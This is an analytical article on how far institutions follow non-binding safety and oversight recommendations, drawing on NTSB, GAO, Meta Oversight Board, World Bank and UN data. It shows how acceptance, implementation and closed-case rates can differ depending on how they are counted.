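# How often institutions adopt non-binding safety and oversight recommendations

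## What a non-binding recommendation is and which bodies issue them

A non-binding recommendation is a specific action that an oversight body (the adviser) asks an organisation (the recipient) to take, without legal power to compel it. Accident investigators, government auditors, inspectors general and ombudsmen work mainly by recommendation. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has had an Oversight Board since 2020. The board can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only advise it on its rules. Recipients decide whether to act, so the value of such oversight depends heavily on how often they follow the advice. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence also take non-binding outside advice, but they have done so for only a few years, while some of the older advisers have records going back decades.

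### Recommendations, orders, judgments and regulations

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975) contains several of the instruments that people confuse with recommendations. A regulation is a general rule that binds everyone it covers, usually with a penalty for breaking it. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully gave an airline hazardous material in breach of the regulations risked a $25,000 fine and five years in prison. An order requires a particular party to do something. The Act let the Secretary of Transportation order compliance with railway safety rules and let federal courts enforce those orders. A court judgment settles a dispute between parties, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

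The same Act made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. Congress told the NTSB to propose corrective steps and argue for them in public, but set no penalty for ignoring them.

A recommendation can still have legal consequences. Some recipients have a response duty, which requires them to answer by a deadline but not to agree. The Secretary of Transportation, for example, has 90 days to answer the NTSB. A legislature can also create a legal duty by writing the advice into law. In July 2015 the NTSB recommended crash-resistant fuel systems for all newly built helicopters, including those of older design. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil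 aviation regulator, to evaluate its standards for these systems and update them as necessary.

### The life of a recommendation

On 4 September 2022 a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane pitched nose-down near Mutiny Bay, Washington, and hit the water, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page reports that investigators found a lock ring missing from the actuator that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Without the ring, a clamp nut unscrewed in flight, the actuator came apart and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch. Investigators also found maintenance practices and documents that could let such an assembly error go unnoticed.

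When it drafts recommendations, the NTSB turns findings like these into requests that a named organisation can carry out. Manufacturers, operators and regulators lend the NTSB technical staff during the fact-finding, and they may submit their own analyses. But the conclusions rest on the work of the NTSB's own staff, and the board members must hold most of their discussions of an investigation in public, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NTSB can issue a recommendation before an investigation ends. After Mutiny Bay, it addressed several to the FAA, the Canadian regulator and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. Three of them, numbered A-23-6 to A-23-8, concerned the lock ring, unapproved moisture seals that made the actuator harder to assemble, and the instructions in the maintenance manual.

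A recipient that responds by agreeing or promising to act has accepted the recommendation. It has implemented the recommendation only when it has done what the adviser asked, or something the adviser regards as equivalent. De Havilland Canada rewrote its manual to require mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the actuator. It added checks, including that the clamp nut has only one drilled hole and sits fully against the bearing. It also sent all operators a message saying that the moisture seals were not approved parts and to get in touch if they found any.

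During follow-up, the adviser checks what the recipient has done. The NTSB monitors each recommendation until it decides to stop tracking it, a step called closure that usually takes several years to reach. It closed the three Mutiny Bay recommendations on 15 April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, having judged the actions of the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, adequate. This is a hand-picked success, since the NTSB publicises a few such closures every month. Closure established only that the manufacturer had done its part, not whether every operator had removed the seals. An adoption rate can count acceptance, implementation or effect.

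When a recipient does not act, an adviser can do little except repeat its recommendation publicly. After failures in Meta's handling of Brazil's October 2022 presidential election, Meta's Oversight Board called on the company to build a framework for measuring its election work and to share the metrics. In an October 2026 statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had still not established public metrics for how well its enforcement works.

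### Investigators, auditors and ombudsmen

Public advisory bodies tend to have considerable power to gather evidence but very little power to make anyone act on it. The NTSB, for example, can subpoena witnesses and documents under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, and can sue anyone who refuses. It also hears appeals by pilots and mariners against penalties from the FAA and the Coast Guard, so some of its decisions are binding. But it cannot make a regulator, manufacturer, airline or state government adopt a safety recommendation.

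The President appoints the NTSB's five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must have technical qualifications. Congress funds the agency through annual appropriations. By statute the President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection may no longer hold. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn the 91-year-old precedent that had kept presidents from removing members of independent agencies (Hsu and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*).

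The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and programmes on behalf of Congress, which funds it. The President appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a single 15-year term with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders suggests candidates. The GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can go to court for them, but it cannot make an agency change how it runs a programme. It also makes recommendations to bodies that issue their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2013 the GAO told the NTSB to keep improving several things, including its process for closing out safety recommendations.

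An inspector general audits and investigates a department from inside it. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the President appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent, while agency heads appoint those of many smaller bodies. Congress funds each office as part of its department's budget. Inspectors general report to both the department head and Congress. They can subpoena documents but cannot give orders to the managers whose work they criticise. The President can dismiss those he appoints after giving Congress notice and reasons.

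Ombudsmen investigate complaints from members of the public, usually about public bodies. Parliaments often choose them, as the European Parliament does in electing the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and is funded from the EU budget. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can summon witnesses and demand documents much as a High Court judge can, but it cannot make a government department pay the compensation it recommends. Some ombudsmen can make binding decisions, such as Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind a firm once the customer accepts them.

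### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board issues both binding decisions and non-binding recommendations. Meta can bring it a case, as can users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals. A panel of members, normally five, decides whether Meta was right to remove the content or leave it up, and the whole Board reviews the draft before publication. Under the Board's charter (2023), Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so could violate the law, and the bylaws (2025) give it seven days to comply. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and treat them the same way if it has the technical and operational capacity. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, all three kinds of case decision bind Meta: standard, expedited (for urgent cases), and summary (for posts on which Meta has already reversed its original decision).

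Rulings on whole accounts are newer, and it is less clear whether they bind Meta. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the Board's agreement in the second half of 2025 to review, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Under the bylaws, the Board's decision "on each case" binds Meta, which seems to cover accounts. But the charter gives the Board power to allow or remove content and to uphold or reverse a designation that led to an enforcement outcome. It does not mention restoring accounts, and the seven-day rule applies only to content.

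An Oversight Board ruling can restore a post, but everything the Board proposes beyond the case in hand is advice. It can recommend that Meta rewrite the rule under which it removed the post, or change how its reviewers and software apply that rule to billions of users. Most recommendations come with case decisions. Others are part of policy advisory opinions, which Meta requests on broader questions, such as how to extend Community Notes, its system of user-written context for posts, to more countries. The bylaws expressly make both kinds of recommendation non-binding. In the Board's charter, Meta commits to "taking action" on recommendations, but the charter defines this only as analysing what implementation would require, considering the recommendation in its formal policy process, and communicating openly about what it did as a result.

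Meta must respond publicly to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations and policy advisory opinions within 60 days of publication. This deadline appears in the Board's bylaws but not in its charter. Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, originally promised a response within 30 days, and Meta's *further asked questions* page still gives that figure. Under the bylaws, Meta can amend the article containing the deadline after consulting the Board, if the individual managers of the Board's operating company consent. The Board itself must consent only if the change would remove an authority it already has.

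Meta funds the Board through a trust and selects the trustees. It cannot take back money it has given. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and contracts with the Board's members, and the individual trustees also manage that company. The Board approves new members by majority vote, and the company's managers then appoint them. The managers may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

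The trustees have to ask Meta for any future money. In April 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. The following month the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the Board had new money to carry it through 2028. Reuters put the sum at $13 million. In 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. So although the trust protects members from punishment for an unwelcome ruling, the Board still depends on the company it advises.

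The NTSB can force a company to hand over evidence but not to fix anything. Meta's Oversight Board has nearly the opposite powers. It can force Meta to restore a post, but Meta may refuse its requests for information on several grounds, including Meta's own judgment that the Board does not reasonably need the information.

### Why advice and not command

The NTSB says it has no authority to regulate, fund or take part in running any form of transport. The U.S. Congress found in 1975 that investigating an accident properly means appraising the regulators' own rules and practices and reaching conclusions that "may be critical of or adverse to" those agencies and their officials, which only a wholly separate body could do. If the NTSB also wrote the rules, it would sooner or later have to investigate a crash that its own rules had failed to prevent.

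The Congressional Research Service explains that the NTSB deliberately does not consider costs and benefits when it drafts a recommendation. Nobody asks it to weigh one safety measure against other uses of the money, so it can say what would have prevented the accident and leave the regulator to decide whether the remedy is affordable. This makes the advice frank, but it also means that a refusal is sometimes reasonable, so it is a mistake to expect recipients to adopt every recommendation, even in a well-run system.

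Making recommendations non-binding probably also helps investigators get information. They depend on engineers from the companies involved, who may know things about the equipment that nobody else does, and those companies would have more reason to withhold information if the investigator could also impose the remedy. Relying on them carries a risk, since a company that helps to establish the facts may try to steer the findings.

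For Meta's Oversight Board, the case for non-binding recommendations rests more on scale. Restoring one post takes Meta almost no effort, while a policy change can affect every user and require a lot of engineering. Facebook said in 2020 that it would send the more substantial recommendations through its full policy process for that reason. Critics regard the recommendations' lack of binding force as the central weakness. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights argued in Dawn's *Facebook board admits ‘frustrations’ in oversight work* (2025) that effective oversight would need "the power to actually make systemic changes" to Meta's platforms. His complaint fits what happened to Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, ended it in January 2025. In April, the Board criticised the company for acting hastily and recommended that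 it study how well the replacement worked.

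## Acceptance, implementation and effect: what an adoption rate counts

An adoption rate can count acceptance (agreeing to act), implementation (acting as asked, or in an equivalent way) or, in principle, effect. A recommendation's effect is the change that would not have happened without it. EUROSAI's *Follow-up of the implementation of audit recommendations* (2020), a survey of 33 public audit institutions in Europe, similarly defines impact as the change that results from an audit. Most adoption rates count acceptance or implementation, because effect is much harder to measure.

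### Promises, actions and results

The World Bank's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), reports to the bank's board. Managers don't have to follow its recommendations, but for years they responded to them with action plans. According to *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* (Edwards, 2018), IEG reviewed the plans that followed its environmental evaluations. In five cases managers had promised a workshop or more training. An acceptance rate would count all five as successes, even though the workshop or training never took place in four of them.

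Institutions can accept many more recommendations than they implement. The Joint Inspection Unit is the UN's external oversight body and advises 28 UN organisations. Roscher (2024), in *Review of consideration of and action taken on the reports and recommendations*, reported that these organisations had accepted 74% of the recommendations the unit issued in 2017–2021 and had implemented 75% of those they accepted. The 75% excludes recommendations the organisations rejected or had not yet decided on. Multiplying the two figures gives an implementation rate of about 56% for all the unit's recommendations.

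Counts of unimplemented recommendations can mislead in the same way. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor (2025) made 1,200 recommendations over five years and found that recipients had agreed to but not fully implemented 69 of them (6%). The other 94% is not an implementation rate, because it includes any recommendations that recipients rejected.

An action is harder to classify when it matches a recommendation's wording but misses its purpose. In ten of the environmental cases, World Bank managers largely produced the new tools or guidance they had planned, but the bank's operational staff made little use of them. The bank implemented the recommendation if it was to issue guidance, but probably not if it was to change how the bank runs projects. ECG's *Working Group on Evaluation Recommendations, Managements Responses and Feedback Loops* (2018), written by evaluators at development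 banks, describes this disconnect between actions and intent as a common challenge.

Some advisers' definitions give credit for achieving a recommendation's purpose by other means. In its review of recommendations to the Department of Defense, GAO (2008) counted action that met the spirit of a recommendation but not its letter. The NTSB has a separate status for alternative action that achieves the objective. But under either set of definitions, an action that follows the wording and achieves little could still receive credit.

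A recipient may also do what the adviser wanted for reasons of its own. Suppose a railway has already ordered better brakes when an investigator recommends them. The railway accepts and implements the recommendation, but the recommendation has no effect. If a recipient was already complying before the recommendation arrived, the NTSB closes the recommendation as "Reconsidered" and does not credit the recipient with acceptable action. That rule does not cover a recipient that, like the railway, had only made plans.

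Of the 33 institutions in the EUROSAI survey, 16 assess whether their recommendations caused the action that followed. GAO staff ask agencies at least once a year what they have implemented and, separately, whether any benefits can be attributed to GAO's work, according to *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. Attributing benefits takes a lot of judgement. For example, GAO claimed $89 billion in financial benefits from its defence work over seven years, including $4 billion from the cancellation of the Army's Crusader artillery programme, a decision that surely had other causes. Even a rejected recommendation can have an effect, for instance by changing a public debate.

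### Three formulas

Even people who agree on what implementation means can calculate very different rates from the same records. Let N be the number of recommendations issued, I the number implemented, D the number closed because the recipient declined them, and P the number in progress. The cohort rate is I/N at a stated date. The closed-case rate is I/(I+D), which excludes recommendations that are still open. The progress-inclusive rate is (I+P)/N.

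Suppose an adviser has issued 100 recommendations. Recipients have implemented 55, declined 10 and are still working on 30. The other 5 no longer apply, perhaps because a company went out of business. The table shows the three rates today, and what they would be if recipients eventually implemented none or all of the 30 unfinished recommendations.

| Rate | Today | If recipients decline all 30 | If recipients implement all 30 |
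|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort rate | 55/100 = 55% | 55/100 = 55% | 85/100 = 85% |
| Closed-case rate | 55/65 ≈ 85% | 55/95 ≈ 58% | 85/95 ≈ 89% |
| Progress-inclusive rate | 85/100 = 85% | 55/100 = 55% | 85/100 = 85% |

Two of today's rates are both about 85% by coincidence. The closed-case rate excludes the 30 unfinished recommendations, while the progress-inclusive rate counts them all as successes. The closed-case rate also excludes the 5 recommendations that events overtook. If an adviser grouped those with the refusals, as GAO's category "closed-not implemented" does, the rate would be 55/70, or 79%.

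The cohort and closed-case rates can differ widely, as GAO's defence figures show. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2007, GAO made 2,726 recommendations to the Department of Defense. By October 2008, the department had implemented 1,682 of them, GAO had closed 286 as not implemented, and 758 remained open. GAO published the cohort rate, which was 62%. The closed-case rate works out at 85%. For the 2007 recommendations alone, most of which were still open, the cohort rate was 12% and the closed-case rate was 79%.

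The closed-case rate is useful because it does not count unfinished work on recent recommendations against the recipient. It can also serve as a forecast if the open recommendations end up like the closed ones. In GAO's data it would have been a fairly good forecast, since the department eventually implemented 80% to 83% of the recommendations from each of the years 2001 to 2004. But the forecast depends on the adviser closing failed recommendations promptly. When a recipient disagrees and the NTSB still hopes to persuade it, the recommendation stays open with the status "Unacceptable Response", so a closed-case rate leaves out the refusal.

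The progress-inclusive rate, a form that Meta's Oversight Board has used, depends on what "in progress" means, which could be anything from a law that needs one more vote to a project that has barely begun. After the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, a public inquiry made recommendations in two phases. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) covers all 58 from the second phase and the last 3 from the first. It lists 30 as complete and 31 as in progress, so the government has completed 49% of them. Since it has declined none, the closed-case and progress-inclusive rates are both 100%, and they would have been 100% after it completed the first one.

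### Who grades

The recipient of a recommendation usually knows most about what it has done, but it also has the strongest reason to overstate it. In 2017 the Joint Inspection Unit recommended that UN organisations propose to their governing bodies a concrete course of action on the unit's reports. Fourteen of 18 organisations reported, in a tracking system they fill in themselves, that they had accepted and implemented this recommendation. Roscher found that only four had fully done so: the World Food Programme, the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

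This casts doubt on the unit's other figures. Roscher's review gives a 97% implementation rate for the accepted recommendations from that 2017 report, which is hard to reconcile with only four of 18 organisations having implemented one of the seven recommendations. The unit had intended to verify more of what organisations told it, but lacked the resources. Its overall implementation rate of 75% is therefore based largely on what the recipients reported.

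Advisers that check whether their recommendations were carried out often find unfinished work, even when the recipient has had time to act. *Corrective Action Verification Government Purchase Card Program and Government Travel Card Program* (2022), by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG), reviewed 23 recommendations from January 2020 about staff purchase and travel cards and found that the department had not completed its corrective action on 5 of them. Such checks take time, and few auditors can make them for every recommendation. In the EUROSAI survey, 7 of the 33 institutions relied entirely on documents or the recipient's own replies. The other 26 carried out follow-up audits, but generally only for the more important matters.

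Advisers also have a stake in the grades they give. GAO uses its implementation rate to measure its own performance, so it benefits from a high figure. It requires a senior executive and its quality office to review every recommendation that staff report as implemented, but both reviewers work for GAO. The EUROSAI report notes that auditors who want a better percentage can write recommendations that are easy to implement. Honest grading would not reveal this, because the recipient would have done everything the auditors asked.

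A third party has less at stake. In one country EUROSAI surveyed, parliament's public accounts committee compiles the overall results of follow-up. Such a committee will usually know less about the subject than the auditors and will probably have to rely on them for much of its evidence. The World Bank instead had IEG and the bank's managers each rate the same action plans, which at least made their disagreements visible.

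### How long recipients have had

GAO's defence figures also show how much the length of the window matters. By October 2008 the Department of Defense had implemented 80% of the recommendations from fiscal year 2001 but only 12% of those from 2007. It had had at most two years to work on the later group, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean it had become less cooperative. The figure was 82% for 2004 and 47% for 2005, a sudden drop that may partly reflect when GAO checked. GAO's *Recommendations* page now uses a four-year window, over which recipients implement about 75% of recommendations.

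Many European auditors follow up much sooner, generally one year after publishing a performance or compliance audit, and six of the institutions in the EUROSAI survey never check again. An auditor that checked the Pentagon only once, after a year, might have recorded a rate close to GAO's 12% and missed most of the later implementation.

An implementation rate can also fall because recipients had less time to act before the count. Roscher describes the Joint Inspection Unit's rate as stagnating, at 75% compared with 80% in the 2017 review. But the 2017 review covered reports from 2006 to 2012, so even the newest were more than four years old. The later review covered reports from 2017 to 2021, and the newest were only about two years old at the time of the count. Recipients may therefore have been no slower to implement recommendations than before.

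Without a common rule, each recipient can choose its own reporting period. GAO (2023) examined what US agencies told Congress about their open recommendations and found that some agencies covered a single year and others several. One agency left out everything issued after January 2021, while another included recommendations from as late as January 2023.

### What counts as one recommendation

An adviser may send the same recommendation to many organisations. The Joint Inspection Unit (2017) counts it once for each organisation, so a recommendation to ten UN bodies counts ten times as much as a recommendation to one. This probably lowers the Unit's overall acceptance rate, because organisations accepted 68.8% of the recommendations in reports addressed to several of them, compared with 83.3% in reports about a single organisation. The inspectors blamed the lower rate on governing bodies that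 did not discuss the multi-organisation reports properly or at all.

An adoption rate can change greatly depending on whether it counts recommendations or each recipient's response to them. Suppose an investigator sends one recommendation to ten airlines, nine of which comply, and nine other recommendations to a regulator, which rejects them all. Counting responses gives 9 adoptions out of 19, or 47%. Counting recommendations gives either 10% or 0%, depending on whether compliance by nine of the ten airlines counts as adoption.

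The implementation rate also depends on how recommendations are drafted. GAO keeps a recommendation open if the recipient has completed only some of its parts, so a four-part recommendation with three parts complete does not count as implemented. If GAO had issued the parts as four separate recommendations, the same work would have produced a rate of 75%.

None of these counts distinguishes vital recommendations from trivial ones. If a recipient follows nine recommendations to correct forms but ignores a tenth to replace a dangerous valve, its adoption rate is 90%. Only six of the 33 institutions in the EUROSAI survey classify their recommendations, for example by importance.

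### How much credit partial implementation earns

GAO gives no credit for partly implemented recommendations, but other advisers do. If 20 of the 55 successes in the invented example were only partial, the cohort rate would be 55% with full credit for them, 45% with half credit and 35% with none.

The World Bank's ratings produced an even wider range of adoption rates. IEG rated an action plan "complete" if managers had carried out all of it, "high" if at least 90%, and "substantial" if more than half. IEG's *Tracking Implementation through the Management Action Record* reports that, of recommendations in their fourth year, 20% were rated complete, 52% high or complete, and more than 90% at least substantial. Edwards reported that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, took the last figure as good news and objected when the head of IEG did not. Neither disputed the figure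 itself, but they disagreed about whether carrying out slightly more than half of a plan was a success.

A deeper fault of the scale was that it measured progress against plans the managers had written themselves. IEG complained that these plans were often too unambitious to achieve what its recommendations intended, so even a "complete" rating could mean that the bank had fallen short. Evaluators and managers alike called the tracking a "box-ticking exercise". In 2020 the bank's board committee endorsed a reform. IEG's *2020 Management Action Record Reform* (2020) says the reform was meant to put more weight on the recommendations' intended outcomes. The bank dropped the action plans, and IEG's *Management Action Record* page says that neither side rates progress any longer. IEG now reviews follow-up in words, so it comes closer to measuring effect but has no percentage to publish.

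## Closure judged by the adviser: the NTSB and other accident investigators

Unlike the World Bank, the NTSB still grades every reply to its recommendations, and it decides for itself when a recipient has done enough. Its best-known figure, an 82% implementation rate, covers only closed cases, so it leaves out disagreements that are still open.

### How the NTSB grades a reply

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation the NTSB sends the Secretary in writing within 90 days, stating whether the Secretary intends to adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The answer must include a timetable for whatever the Secretary adopts and detailed reasons for whatever the Secretary refuses. The NTSB must post each recommendation and response in a free online database. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year on the recommendations about airline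 operations, listing refusals and unfinished work and explaining any missed deadline.

On 28 July 2026 the Department of Transportation (DOT) replaced the internal procedures it had used since 1994. The new order, *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), gives DOT agencies 30 days to answer an urgent recommendation. They must meet with the NTSB at least quarterly and tell the department's policy office about any impasse, including one over the cost of regulation. The order requires agencies to identify the "barriers" that prevent adoption, whereas the statute lists refusal as the third possible answer.

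Manufacturers, airlines and state governments have no such duty under this statute, but the NTSB asks them for the same things: a reply within 90 days (30 if urgent), a timetable, and an update at least once a year. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* gives "Please respond" as its first tip.

Every recommendation starts with the status "Open—Await Response". When a reply arrives, NTSB staff evaluate it and draft a letter assigning a new status, which the board members review and approve. While a recommendation is open, the NTSB classes the response as acceptable if the recipient's plan would satisfy the agency once completed, and as unacceptable if the recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that the agency rejects, or moves too slowly. Only a board vote can close a recommendation.

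The table gives the NTSB's definition of each main closing label and shows how the NTSB counts it in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

| Closing label | When the NTSB uses it | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the NTSB had envisaged | Acceptable |
| Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the NTSB recommended | Acceptable |
| Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the objective in another way | Acceptable |
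| Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and more discussion would not change its mind, or it missed the time goals | Unacceptable |
| Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | Unacceptable |
| Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the NTSB that the action would not work or would cause other problems, was already complying, or could not perform the action | Neither |
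| No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the recommendation | Neither |
| Superseded | The NTSB issued a better recommendation that includes what still mattered in the old one | Neither |

The "Reconsidered" label lets a recipient justify rejecting a recommendation. For example, an agency that shows that a proposed fix would create a new hazard is not recorded as having failed. Cost is not among the listed grounds, however, so an agency that refuses because of the expense will probably have its response classified as unacceptable, even if its cost estimates are correct.

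The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a very similar procedure. According to the CSB, its staff evaluate replies, its board votes on each status, and a recommendation stays open until there is evidence of appropriate action. A rate based only on closed cases would therefore leave out open disagreements for the CSB too.

### A rate that hardly moves

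The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients implemented 82% of them. The figure was almost the same a generation ago. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) gives an annual "acceptance rate" that was 80.5% in 1988, peaked at 82.5% in 1999 and was 82.2% in 2008. It never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next. "Acceptance" probably means that the NTSB accepted what the recipient had done, not merely that the recipient had agreed to act.

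This steadiness is weak evidence of how recipients behaved in any particular year. The current 82% covers every closure in the agency's history, and the older series is so smooth that it was almost certainly cumulative too. New cases barely change a cumulative rate based on thousands of earlier ones. If the NTSB closed another 125 recommendations next year and judged every response unacceptable, the all-time rate would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

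The other 18% were not all refusals. If the 13,000 include every kind of closure, as the NTSB's wording suggests, the 18% includes recommendations that the NTSB withdrew, replaced or dropped because a company had gone out of business. Excluding those would raise the rate, but counting refusals still on the open list would lower it.

The rate also leaves out changes made without a recommendation. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations but recorded 356 "safety actions", its term for improvements that result from an investigation before or without a formal recommendation. After a fishing vessel struck an uncharted rock near Karluk, Alaska, for example, the NTSB raised the matter with the government's chart-makers, who added the rock to the electronic chart. If recipients often fix simple problems this way, formal recommendations will tend to address harder ones, and the 82% will understate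 the NTSB's influence.

### Two counts for 2025

The NTSB has published two different counts of closures for 2025. Its annual report lists 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures, which makes 90% acceptable. Its website, updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable, or 88% acceptable.

Both publications include essentially the same note on method: the NTSB counts each recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient. Because the note is the same in both, it cannot explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the website, contrary to the note, counts each recommendation's closure only once.

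The figures for urgent recommendations support this. The annual report lists 16 acceptable closures and the website lists 3. Thirteen of the 16 were in highway safety. In March 2025 the NTSB had sent urgent recommendations to the 30 owners of 68 bridges, asking them to assess the risk that a ship would bring their bridges down, as the container ship *Dali* had done to Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge a year earlier. If the 13 highway closures were for individual bridge owners, and the website shows a recommendation as closed only when every owner has dealt with it, the website would omit those 13 and list the other 3.

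The two closed-case rates are close because the choice of unit shrinks both columns. The unit matters much more for the number of recommendations issued in 2025, which is 131 if each counts once and 302 if each counts once per recipient. Dividing the NTSB's implemented closures by the roughly 15,700 recommendations it has ever issued would not give a simple cohort rate, because the closures are a count of recipients.

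### Results by recipient

The NTSB breaks down its 2025 figures for the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard. The closed-case rates below follow from its counts.

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Closed-case rate | Still open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
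| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | none closed | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 100% | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | none closed | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |

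All other recipients, such as manufacturers, operators, trade associations and states, account for the remaining 77 acceptable and 5 unacceptable closures, an acceptable rate of 94%. In 2025, then, the NTSB had a higher rate with organisations that had no duty to respond as the Secretary must than with the federal bodies in the table. This may be because it asks different things of them. A company can rewrite a manual in weeks, but a regulator often has to write a rule for a whole industry.

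The FAA's 60% is based on only 15 closures, and its six failures come from two batches of recommendations. Three date from 2019 and concern commercial flights, including air tours, that operate under looser rules than other passenger services. The NTSB wanted one set of national standards for all air tours in powered aircraft. The FAA pointed to a 2024 rule that required commercial air tour operators to set up safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. The NTSB answered that such a system is no substitute for standards. The other three date from 2021. Two concern how FAA inspectors oversee an airline going through a merger, bankruptcy or other upheaval, and the third concerns wiring errors in the antiskid systems of landing gear.

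The Coast Guard's single failure was on a 2012 NTSB recommendation to bring its post-accident testing of civilian employees into line with a federal regulation. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests for them but not alcohol tests, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable in 2025.

In six of these seven cases, the agency said it had already addressed the recommendation or fulfilled its intent. If the agencies had graded themselves, they could have claimed 42 successes out of 43, or 98%. Under the NTSB's grading, the rate was 84%. The sample is small, and the NTSB is not a neutral judge of its own advice, but the gap gives some idea of how far a self-reported rate can differ from the adviser's.

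### What the closed-case rate hides

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates the safety of cars and trucks, has a closed-case rate of 100% for 2025, but it also has 62 open recommendations with unacceptable responses, more than the FAA. A recipient can get a high rate by carrying out the easy recommendations and stalling on the rest. The FAA's rate is lower partly because the NTSB gave up on six recommendations to the agency that year.

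If the NTSB had given up on all 197 disagreements at the end of 2025, the combined rate for the bodies in the table would have dropped from 84% to 15%, without any of them behaving differently. That figure would be misleadingly low because it compares one year's successes with disagreements that had built up over many years. Another 197 failures would lower the all-time rate by only about one percentage point. The hidden disagreements therefore matter most when someone uses a closed-case rate to judge one agency or one year.

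The NTSB has good reason to keep these recommendations open, because closing them would mean conceding defeat when it could keep pressing for their adoption. It repeated several old recommendations in its 2025 accident reports. But keeping them open also makes the statistics harder to interpret.

A closed-case rate also does not measure volume, so a recipient that resolved half as many recommendations could keep the same percentage. The NTSB closed 113 recommendations acceptably in 2025, well below its average of 188 a year for 2021–2025. The NTSB says only that the number fluctuates for various reasons.

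### The FAA's record since 2000

*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, reports an analysis of the NTSB's database by the news programme InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University. Over about 25 years, the NTSB had issued 1,752 aviation recommendations, 1,396 of them to the FAA. It had closed nearly 25% of those sent to the FAA as unacceptable or superseded. Another 187 were open, and about a third of those had unacceptable responses, which is consistent with the NTSB's own count of 60 at the end of 2025.

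The 25% is not a refusal rate, because when the NTSB supersedes a recommendation, it issues a better one in its place, and the recipient may have been willing to carry out either. But the recipient had not finished carrying out the original when it was replaced, and the journalists note that the new recommendation followed another crash.

Even so, the analysis suggests that the FAA does worse than the all-time average. If the 1,396 recommendations include the 187 still open, then even if the FAA implemented all those left after subtracting the 187 and the 25%, it would have implemented about 62% of the cohort and 71% of the closed recommendations, against 82% for all recipients since 1967. The FAA told the journalists that it agrees with "the vast majority" of NTSB recommendations, which can also be true, since it may agree to more than it carries out.

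Some of the gap comes from partial implementation. In August 2006 a Comair regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short for the jet, and 49 people died. The FAA carried out all but two of the 11 recommendations that followed. One of those two called for all types of commercial aircraft to have equipment that warns pilots when they are lined up on the wrong runway. The FAA acted for the airlines but not for other for-hire flights, and the NTSB closed the recommendation without an acceptable result.

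Other recommendations stay open for years. Fifteen had been outstanding for more than a decade, including one from the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River. In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and a monitoring programme for charter and commuter flights. Later accidents have led it to repeat that recommendation five times. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in those accidents, including nine in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Recorders would not necessarily have prevented these deaths, because they mainly help operators spot bad habits and investigators explain crashes.

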